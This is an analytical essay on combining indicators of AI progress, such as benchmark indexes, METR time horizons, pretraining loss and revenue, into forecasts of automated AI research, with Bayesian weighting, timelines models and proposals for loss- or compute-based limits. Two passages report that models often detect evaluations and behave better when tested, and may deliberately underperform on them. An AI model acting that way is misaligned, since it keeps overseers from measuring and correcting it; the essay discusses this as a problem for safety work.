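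| OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue | 4.7-fold in 2025 | 4.8-fold a year in the third quarter of 2026 | 1.0 |
| US productivity | 2.2% a year | 2.1% in the latest year | 1.0 |

The ECI row compares GPT-5.2 Pro with Claude Fable 5.2, and its range allows for Epoch's change of method. Its estimate is probably a little high because it ends on an unusually strong model. The range for the time horizon depends on whether the earlier trend starts with models from 2023 or 2024. The figure for loss, from Cotra and Denain, is so high partly because the earlier slope was close to zero. All these ratios are rougher than they look because capability has no natural scale.

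The word "earlier" in the unit matters because the same gap converts to different amounts of time at different paces. On METR's chart of the AECI, some unreleased Anthropic models score 1.6 to 1.7 points above public models with the same date. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter dprkay (2026) converts this gap to three weeks of progress at the new pace of 29 points a year. At the old pace, it would be nearly six weeks. Both figures are correct, but mixing them would suggest a change of pace that never happened.

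A ratio also can't always distinguish a one-time jump from a faster trend. dprkay found that METR's data fit quite well if Anthropic made one large jump with Mythos and then improved 1.63 times as fast as before. In that case, the year since October 2025 brought nearly two years of progress at the earlier rate, but the next year would bring only about 1.6.

### Look for shared errors

A constant error barely changes a pace ratio because it affects both slopes in the same way. If METR's human times were all wrong by a factor of 2.3 in the same direction, the doubling time would hardly change. When ErnestScribbler included the uncertainty in those times, the margins of error on individual horizons widened by only 14%.

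Errors that grow over time are much worse. AI developers have increasingly trained models on tasks that a computer can check, which raises the ECI, the AECI and the time horizon together, while models still lag on tasks that need judgement. Uplift experiments have a growing error in the opposite direction. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) found in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that more software developers now refuse to work without AI, so the more useful AI becomes, the more such an experiment will understate its effect.

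Shared errors reduce how much the indicators tell us in total. Suppose that n indicators are equally noisy, and that the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The average of all n is then only as precise as the average of this many independent indicators:

effective number = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Five indicators whose errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.6 count as 5/(1 + 4 × 0.6), or about 1.5 independent indicators. Fifty would count as only about 1.6. Adding one indicator with unrelated errors to the original five would bring the total to about 2.5, a much larger gain than adding 45 more of the same kind.

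Shared errors also make indicators agree more closely, so agreement can mislead. Suppose each of the five indicators has a typical error of 10 points. If the errors were independent, the readings would also differ from one another by about 10 points. If the errors had a correlation of 0.6, the readings would differ by only about 6 points, because part of each error is common to all five. A forecaster who used that spread to estimate the average's margin of error would get about 3 points, when the true margin is about 8.

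Much of the apparent agreement about AI progress is between indicators that are not independent. Epoch AI describes the 2024 speed-ups in the ECI and METR's time horizon as consistent, but the two measures share data and a focus on programming. Both also combine short, simple tasks with newer, multi-step ones, which could make progress appear to accelerate even if ability were rising steadily. Pretraining loss is more independent, since Ivanov found that about half of open-weight models' progress on the ECI came without any fall in loss.

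Indicators can also appear to disagree when they are based on the same data. In May, Todd asked whether to trust Epoch's index, on which Mythos appeared to be on trend, or Anthropic's, on which it appeared to represent six months of progress in two months. A reader replied that both results came from Anthropic's scores, which someone had converted to Epoch's scale to compare Mythos with other companies' models. The results were compatible because Mythos was ahead of Anthropic's own trend and roughly on the industry's.

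Written sources can also rely on the same evidence. METR's judgement that Anthropic's pace has doubled relies partly on the AECI, which rose 1.9 times as fast. Cotra's view that Anthropic has crossed its threshold relies on METR's report, as do the Associated Press story and Mowshowitz's commentary. Together, these sources provide only the AECI result and the opinion of a few METR staff about evidence that Anthropic redacted.

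### Weight each indicator by its bearing on the question

An indicator is useful here if we would expect it to look different depending on whether the pace of AI progress had doubled. American productivity would probably be growing at about 2% in 2026 either way, so it should get no weight. OpenAI's loss deserves less weight than its ratio of 7.1 suggests, because if gw is right that the company released two years of delayed gains at once, the loss would have fallen steeply even without a lasting change of pace.

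METR had to weigh evidence in this way when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report of February 2026. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, and cited a survey of its staff. METR (2026) considered the survey so weak that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report's evidence. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated research in any important field.

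Bayes' rule turns weights like these into a probability. We start with the odds that the pace has doubled and multiply them by a likelihood ratio for each indicator. The ratio is how probable the observation would be if the pace had doubled, divided by how probable it would be otherwise. All the numbers in this example are invented:

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds of a doubling | Probability |
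|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| A first index rises much faster | 3 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| A second index, with many of the same tests, also does | 1.3 | 3.9 to 1 | 80% |
| A third index, with different tests, shows no change | 0.5 | 1.95 to 1 | 66% |

Taken alone, the second index would also favour a doubling by 3 to 1. If it were independent of the first, the two together would give odds of 9 to 1, or 90%. But once we know that the first index has risen, we already expect the second to rise. Suppose the chance that it rises too is 90% if the pace has doubled and 69% if it hasn't, since the shared tests could have inflated both. The second index then favours a doubling by only 90 to 69, or 1.3 to 1. Treating it as independent would have raised the final estimate from 66% to 82%.

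The starting odds matter about as much as the evidence. A sceptic who began at 1 to 3 and accepted every ratio in the table would end at 39%. The two people would still disagree, but both could see that they differed in their starting odds and not in how they read the indexes.

The hardest part is choosing the ratios, which forecasters can't simply look up. Writing them down still helps, because a forecaster who claims that three coding benchmarks each favour a doubling by 3 to 1 has to explain why the benchmarks' errors would be unrelated.

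### Check the answer on new data

Epoch AI compared its growth curves by how well they predicted later models. A combined estimate should be tested the same way, so it should predict something about a measurement that nobody has made yet.

Two predictions of Mythos's time horizon can be checked against METR's later measurement. Todd used the correlation between Anthropic's index and METR's results to predict an 80% horizon of about 6 hours. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* predicted a 50% horizon of 87 hours, which is what Opus 4.6's 12 hours would grow to in eight and a half months if horizons doubled every three months. METR then measured an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours for an early version of the model. If its success rate fell as gradually with task length as that of Opus 4.6, its 50% horizon was about 31 hours.

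Both predictions were too high by a factor of two or three. The final version may have been somewhat better than the one METR tested, but it seems more likely that the jump on Anthropic's index didn't fully carry over to METR's tasks. Forecasters who convert gains on one measure into gains on another should therefore allow a wide margin of error.

Todd had also listed other signs to watch over the following months, including whether the next big releases would be above the ECI trend and whether Anthropic's revenue would keep growing about 10-fold a year. By September, GPT-6 Astra was almost on the trend line, and Anthropic's revenue growth had slowed to roughly OpenAI's rate. These results count against an acceleration of the whole industry in mid-2026, though METR's later findings at Anthropic and the strong releases of November point the other way. Because Todd chose the signs in advance,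 he could not have picked them to fit the results.

Data from real work provide a tougher check. Naam extrapolated from the ECI that the best models of September should have an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's own estimate of about 12 minutes for work inside the company. With a gap this large, the extrapolated horizon is useless for judging how long a task one can hand to a model at OpenAI. The gap also grew between June and October, so the extrapolation seems to have overstated how fast models were improving at OpenAI's own work over those months, as well as how long a task they could handle.

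### Average, build a model or keep several scenarios?

The simplest way to combine the pace ratios is to average them. Using the middle of each range, the six in the table above have a mean of 2.2, a geometric mean of 1.6 and a median of 1.2. The choice of average, which has nothing to do with AI, therefore determines whether the pace appears to have more than doubled, risen by about 60% or risen by about 20%. The result also depends on which indicators someone happened to collect. Averaging does work well when errors are independent, and it leaves less room for wishful thinking than hand-picked weights do. Those are good reasons to average similar benchmarks into one figure, but not to average benchmarks with productivity.

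A structural model instead uses equations for how one quantity produces another. For example, it might calculate how much faster AI would improve if it made researchers four times as productive. Suppose that better methods account for 56% of progress, and that the pace of progress on methods grows with researchers' labour raised to some power:

| Assumed power | Progress on methods | Overall progress |
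|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 times as fast | 1.3 times as fast |
| 0.5 | 2 times as fast | 1.6 times as fast |
| 0.7 | 2.6 times as fast | 1.9 times as fast |

The main objection is that the power largely determines the answer, and nobody has measured it. Models that project far into the future can also be badly wrong. By Naam's calculation, the original *AI 2027* scenario, a detailed forecast of how AI might automate its own development, implied task lengths more than 100 times those achieved by AI inside OpenAI and Google.

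If a model is used to combine the indicators, readers can inspect its assumptions, and later evidence can show which one failed. *METR Time Horizons* guessed that AI models would have six-month horizons in early 2028, and that this would probably be enough for AI companies to roughly double the speed of their research. METR now thinks Anthropic's rate of progress has already doubled, mostly because of AI, while the best reported horizon is about a week. Either AI helps researchers long before it can do months of work alone, or METR has overestimated AI's contribution. Averaging the two estimates would have hidden this conflict.

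Todd expected something like AGI in three to four years if the existing trend continued, and in one to two if progress accelerated. Keeping the two scenarios separate avoids a common mistake with averages. If the pace has either stayed the same or doubled, the average is a 1.5-fold increase, which neither scenario predicts. But with enough scenarios, one will fit whatever happens, so the forecaster can never be wrong. To prevent this, each scenario needs a probability and a prediction that the others don't share, and the forecaster must update the probabilities when the results arrive.

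Averaging works best for indicators of the same kind, and structural models help to estimate the likelihood ratios. The final answer should be a set of scenarios with probabilities rather than a single number, because the evidence from late 2026 is compatible with both no lasting change at the frontier and a doubling.

### The indicators compared

The lags in this table are rough, and each bias is the most likely one and not a certainty.

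| Indicator | What it measures | Lag relative to new models | Likely bias | Errors it shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Operations used in training | Months ahead | Outsiders' recent estimates have been too high | Carries over into estimates of algorithmic efficiency |
| Pretraining loss | How badly a model predicts unseen text | Months ahead | Misses gains from reinforcement learning | Changes in training data also affect benchmarks |
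| ECI and AECI | Scores on many benchmarks | Weeks | Too high for work that is hard to check | Tests and training focus, with each other and the time horizon |
| Time horizon | Length of tasks a model can finish | Weeks to months | Too high for messy work | Same as the ECI, plus errors in human times |
| Uplift experiments | Time people save with AI | Up to a year | Too low when keen users stay away | Few, though the tasks are often easy to check |
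| Staff surveys | Employees' estimates of their own speed-up | Almost none | Too high | Enthusiasm for AI, with company forecasts |
| Revenue | What customers pay | Months | Too high when companies quote run rates | Chip shortages, with compute and chip prices |
| Adoption surveys | Share of firms or people using AI | A year or more | Miss growth among existing users | Slow changes in how firms work, with productivity |
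| Productivity | Output per hour | Several years | Too low while firms reorganise | Same as adoption, plus unrelated economic shocks |
| Expert forecasts | Beliefs about future dates | Up to a year | Too cautious about benchmarks | All the errors of the indicators experts follow |

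## Which disagreements matter most for the time left for safety work?

A safety timeline is the time until AI has a capability that needs a safeguard nobody has yet. Automating AI research is the most important such capability because it could bring all the others sooner. One missing safeguard is a reliable way to test whether a model would behave badly when it isn't being watched. In a progress report for early 2026, METR wrote that models usually detect when someone is testing them and can behave better in response. It also wrote that nobody knows whether simulations can be made realistic enough to prevent models from detecting the test.

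If a safety test takes two years to develop and AI can automate research 30 months from now, researchers will finish the test with six months to spare. If AI can do so 15 months from now, they will finish nine months late. A disagreement about the pace of AI therefore matters for safety work if the estimated dates fall within the next few years and differ by months or more.

### From a time horizon to a date

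A time horizon is the easiest indicator to turn into a date:

time to target = doubling time × log₂(target horizon/present horizon)

METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours. A horizon of one working month (167 hours) is 3.4 doublings from 16 hours, and one working year (2,000 hours) is 7.0 doublings.

| Doubling time | One-month horizon | One-year horizon |
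|---|---|---|
| 212 days (METR's original trend) | 24 months (March 2028) | 49 months (April 2030) |
| 131 days (models since 2023) | 15 months (June 2027) | 30 months (September 2028) |
| 105 days (close to the latest reports) | 12 months (March 2027) | 24 months (March 2028) |

Someone who believes the slowest trend and thinks a one-month horizon is enough to automate research expects automation in March 2028, the same date as someone who believes the fastest trend but thinks it takes a one-year horizon. At a doubling time of 131 days, raising the threshold from one month to one year delays the date by 15 months. Switching from the slowest trend to the fastest brings the date forward by 12 months for the one-month threshold and 25 months for the one-year threshold.

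The starting point matters nearly as much. METR's 95% interval for Mythos ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, a range of 2.7 doublings. At 131 days per doubling, models could reach a one-month horizon anywhere from 7 to 18 months after March 2026. The interval is so wide because only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite were 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*.

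GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon of about 40 hours in September makes the top of that interval hard to believe, though it was measured on a different task suite. If we start from Astra instead of Mythos and again assume a doubling time of 131 days, the one-month horizon still arrives in June 2027. All these dates are for a 50% success rate. METR estimated Mythos's 80% horizon at only 3.1 hours, so requiring 80% success adds about ten months.

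### The AI Futures Model

Using the table requires already knowing which horizon is enough. The AI Futures Model, built by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, predicts when an Automated Coder (an AI worth more to the leading company than its human software engineers) will arrive. The group has to choose the horizon such an AI would need, then estimate how much effective compute (training compute times efficiency) it takes to reach that horizon. The model then calculates when developers will have that much.

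*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) shows how much the inputs matter. Between January and April, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had cut his estimate of the horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and the 80% horizon he thought necessary from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the 80% horizon kept doubling at a constant rate from Opus 4.6's 1 hour 10 minutes, the shorter doubling time would bring the date forward by about 18 months and the lower requirement by another 6.

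A constant rate would still give September 2029, over a year later than Kokotajlo's new median. The model's date is earlier partly because it allows each doubling to be easier than the one before. Small differences in this assumption have large effects. If the horizon has to double seven times and the first doubling takes 131 days, all seven take 30 months at a constant pace, 22 months if each doubling is 10% quicker than the last, and 41 months if each is 10% slower. In the quicker case, even infinitely many doublings would take only 43 months, so the horizon would exceed any length of task by then.

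The parameter controlling this could by itself move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049, according to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note by Thomas Kwa. The AI Futures Project agrees that this is a huge weakness. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* adds that nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

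The group now prefers to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of one means no help, so the group assumes that the excess over one doubles at regular intervals. If uplift were 1.5 today and the excess doubled every six months, uplift would reach 9 in two years. This method avoids having to decide which horizon is enough, but it needs a reliable figure for today's uplift. If the true figure were 1.25 instead of 1.5, reaching 9 would take six months longer.

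### METR's simpler model

Kwa's model leaves out time horizons altogether and has 8 parameters instead of the AI Futures Model's 33. Its main equation describes how fast algorithmic efficiency, S, improves:

dS/dt = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

L is the number of human researchers, C is computing power, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so when AI can do half of all tasks, each remaining task gets twice as much human labour. The exponents α and ζ set the returns to labour and compute, and β sets how quickly further improvements get harder to find. In a second equation, f rises along a logistic curve as effective compute grows.

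In the median run, AI does more than 99% of AI research by about 2032. One of the two parameters that affect that date most is β, which Kwa puts between 0.3 and 1. Once methods are ten times as efficient as today's, the same percentage improvement takes twice as much research as it does now if β is 0.3, and ten times as much if β is 1.

The other is how much extra effective compute it takes to automate more of the work. Kwa's range implies that going from 50% to 73% automation takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. The model starts with effective compute growing 13-fold a year. If that rate never changed, going from 50% to 99% automation would take 2.7 years at the low end of the range and 7.5 years at the high end.

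How much credit labour and compute each deserve for progress is much debated but hardly changes the forecast date, because both are growing quickly. Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or someone deliberately slows it. This forecast deserves less confidence than it seems to, because Kwa's model and the AI Futures Model both assume that enough effective compute will eventually automate nearly all research. Kwa also built the model in about 15 hours from educated guesses, and can't test it against the past because AI did very little of the research before 2025.

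METR's later findings at Anthropic allow a first rough check of Kwa's model. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling in Anthropic's pace, it makes researchers about 5.9 times as productive, by the earlier calculation. In Kwa's model, this requires AI to do 83% of the research tasks. Kwa assumed a share of 25% to 50% in January 2026, and even the fastest settings raise it only to about 80% by October. Either the model projects too slow an increase, or METR overestimated AI's contribution.

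### Feedback from AI-assisted research

The AI Futures Project largely accepted METR's judgement. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, a level of help that came five months later in the *AI 2027* scenario. All of them now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress. A company would then rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human research team without any AI. In August, Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest in the group, had given a 50% chance that this would happen before 2029.

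By other indicators, AI is behind the same scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that quantitative measures were progressing at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they revised to about 75% in July. *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, so at 75% of its pace the world was about four months behind it by July 2026. The scenario is therefore either four months too early or five months too late, depending on the indicator. Both indicators could be right if AI helps researchers more at a given level of ability than the scenario assumed. But METR wouldn't be surprised if Anthropic's pace had risen only 1.3-fold, which would remove most of the reason for moving the forecast to 2027.

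The forecast depends even more on what happens next. Cotra warns that the acceleration could compound, since better models speed up research, which produces better models. A naive extrapolation of this process gives superintelligence within a year. In a milder hypothetical case, the pace is now double what it used to be and doubles again every year:

| Time needed at the old pace | If the pace stays doubled | If it also doubles every year |
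|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1 year | 9 months |
| 5 years | 2.5 years | 1.5 years |
| 10 years | 5 years | 2.2 years |
| 24 years | 12 years | 3.2 years |

Compounding brings a nearby capability forward by only a few months but a distant one by years. The last row covers the distance to AGI, using the median expert's date of 2050. Two people who agree on everything AI can do today and on how much research remains could still disagree by nearly nine years about when AGI will arrive, because only one of them expects compounding.

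Anthropic's progress can't compound for long if only hiring adds to its research labour. AI's help has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace, because easy ideas run out sooner. That help would have to grow much faster for the pace to double again every year.

### Ranking the disagreements

The table compares two positions on each disagreement. Except for the first row, it uses the one-year horizon and a doubling time of 131 days wherever those aren't in dispute.

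| Disagreement | Positions compared | Difference in the date |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback from AI-assisted research | None, or a doubled pace that keeps doubling (for a capability ten years away at the old pace) | About 8 years |
| Transfer beyond verifiable tasks | Real work keeps up with tests, or has horizons 33 times shorter | Nearly 2 years, or more if the gap grows |
| Required threshold | One month or one year | 15 months |
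| Benchmark slope | Doubling every 131 or 89 days | 10 months |
| Economic adoption | Sales support the present growth in training compute, or only half of it | 8 months |

The first two disagreements are closely linked. If models get much better at coding but not at choosing experiments, human researchers will limit the pace of the work, and the acceleration will stop compounding. Evidence about models' judgement therefore affects the forecast through both the gap between tests and real work and the feedback. A study of whether models can choose good research questions would be more useful for safety timelines than another measurement of the ECI's slope.

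The slope ranks low because the data have already ruled out much of the old range. If the doubling time returned to seven months, the one-year horizon would arrive 19 months later than with a doubling time of 131 days, which would put the slope above the threshold in the table. *METR time horizons now 10x year* gives a reason to expect some slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on compute. A developer that uses 1% of its compute for this kind of training can increase it tenfold without buying more chips, but one that already uses half can at most double it. The horizons reported for late 2026 show no slowdown yet.

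Adoption ranks last because AI companies can automate their own research even if hardly anyone else uses their products. It matters mainly because sales help pay for training compute. If weak sales cut the yearly growth of training compute from 5-fold to 2.5-fold, capability would grow about a fifth more slowly by Ho and colleagues' formula, so progress that would have taken 30 months would take 38. Slow adoption could delay AI's effects on most people's jobs by decades but give safety researchers little extra time.

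### Has Anthropic crossed its own warning threshold?

In November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed an early-warning threshold. The two conclusions are compatible because a warning threshold is supposed to come before the danger.

Anthropic's policy sets the threshold at a doubled pace of progress, with AI as a plausible cause. Whether the threshold appears to have been met depends largely on the indicator. The industry's best ECI score is rising 1.2 to 1.5 times as fast as before, and the pace of METR's time horizon has barely changed. A company that relied on either would conclude that it was well below the threshold. Anthropic's own index puts its progress at 1.9 times the earlier pace, and METR, which also draws on the redacted evidence, judges it to be about 2 times. These last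 two estimates are the relevant ones because the policy concerns Anthropic's progress, not the industry's.

Even with the right indicator, the company must decide how sure it needs to be before it acts. The 95% interval around the 1.9 runs from 1.5 to 2.8. If future estimates have proportionally similar margins, a company that acts as soon as the interval includes 2 will act when the estimate reaches about 1.4. One that waits until the whole interval is above 2 will act at about 2.5. The first rule suits an early warning much better, because a false alarm leads to some unnecessary precautions, while waiting for certainty defeats the purpose of the threshold.

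### Limiting AI by its loss

*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want AI companies to agree on a series of limits, with safeguards required before each step up. Pachocki had proposed loss as a measure for these limits a week earlier. In Kaplan's summary, each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone.

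Kaplan is eager to work on shared measures but objects to using loss because it misses much of what makes models capable, companies could easily game it, and limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning has its own alignment problems, as Lorica notes in discussing Anthropic's reply. Companies could also spend the waiting period finding better ways to pretrain. When the limit eased, they could apply all these methods at once, and loss might fall as steeply as OpenAI's did in 2026.

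A limit on loss alone can block a weaker model while allowing a stronger one, as OpenAI's older models show. A rule against a loss below 0.90 would have blocked GPT-4.5 (0.876) but allowed o3 (0.902), although o3 scored 12 points higher on Anthropic's index. Pachocki's proposal partly answers this objection by allowing other measurements alongside loss, but the limit would then depend in large part on those measurements.

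A limit on loss would still slow AI down. Ivanov uses the progress that open-weight models make at equal loss to estimate that a cap could at most halve the speed of progress, with a range of 35% to 75% for the remaining speed. Thirty months of progress would then take about 58 months, with a range of 40 to 86. Ivanov doubts that the estimate fully applies to the leading companies, particularly if a cap made them put all their effort into other kinds of training. But halving the pace would help safety researchers a great deal, and Ivanov thinks it might even be the right amount of slowing.

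The alternative is a limit on training compute, which has the opposite weakness. Some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 used under 10^26 operations, so a limit at that level wouldn't have stopped them. Mowshowitz quotes Tenobrus, a METR employee, who thinks loss is a much better basis for a limit than compute alone because so much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

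Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose limiting the compute that companies use to improve AI, including for research. This would also slow the search for more efficient methods. Deciding what counts is difficult. Counting everything an AI company does would be simplest but would leave no separate allowance for safety research or for giving outsiders access to models, so Westover and Sheffield exempt some kinds of work. They would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than leave real capabilities research outside the limit. They concede that dropping the exemptions for narrow safety work and product development might make the rule easier to enforce.

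A benchmark limit would have caught o3, but it gives developers a reason to want low scores. METR also warns that capable models may deliberately underperform on evaluations. Loss is harder for a model to fake, because the developer measures it before training the model to pursue goals. A rule triggered by crossing either a loss limit or a benchmark limit would catch both GPT-4.5 and o3, but it would also raise more false alarms.

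### Acting too early or too late

Forecasts of AI progress have been both too fast and too slow, but the two errors don't cost the same.

Suppose a safeguard takes 18 months to build, and the capability that needs it will arrive in either 15 months or 30. If work starts now, the safeguard will be three months late in the fast case and a year early in the slow one. If researchers wait a year for better evidence, it will be 15 months late in the fast case and just on time in the slow one. Waiting therefore adds a year without protection in the fast case, and only avoids the drawbacks of working early in the slow one. If that unprotected year would be 20 times as bad as working early, starting now is better as long as the fast case has a probability of at least about 5%.

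The same reasoning supports a pause in AI development much less readily. A pause delays useful products and medical research, and one that proves unnecessary makes the next warning less credible. If not pausing in the fast case were only twice as harmful as pausing needlessly in the slow one, the fast case would need a probability of at least one third to justify a pause. People with the same forecast can therefore reasonably agree on more monitoring but disagree about a pause.

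Overestimating the pace of AI progress can also harm safety work by leading researchers to abandon projects that take years. Suppose a quick project gives a benefit of 1 within a year, and a thorough one gives a benefit of 5 but takes four years and is useless if AI automates research before then. The quick project is better only if the chance of automation within four years is above 80%. Someone who puts that chance at 50% should still prefer the thorough project, though a field with enough people can work on both.
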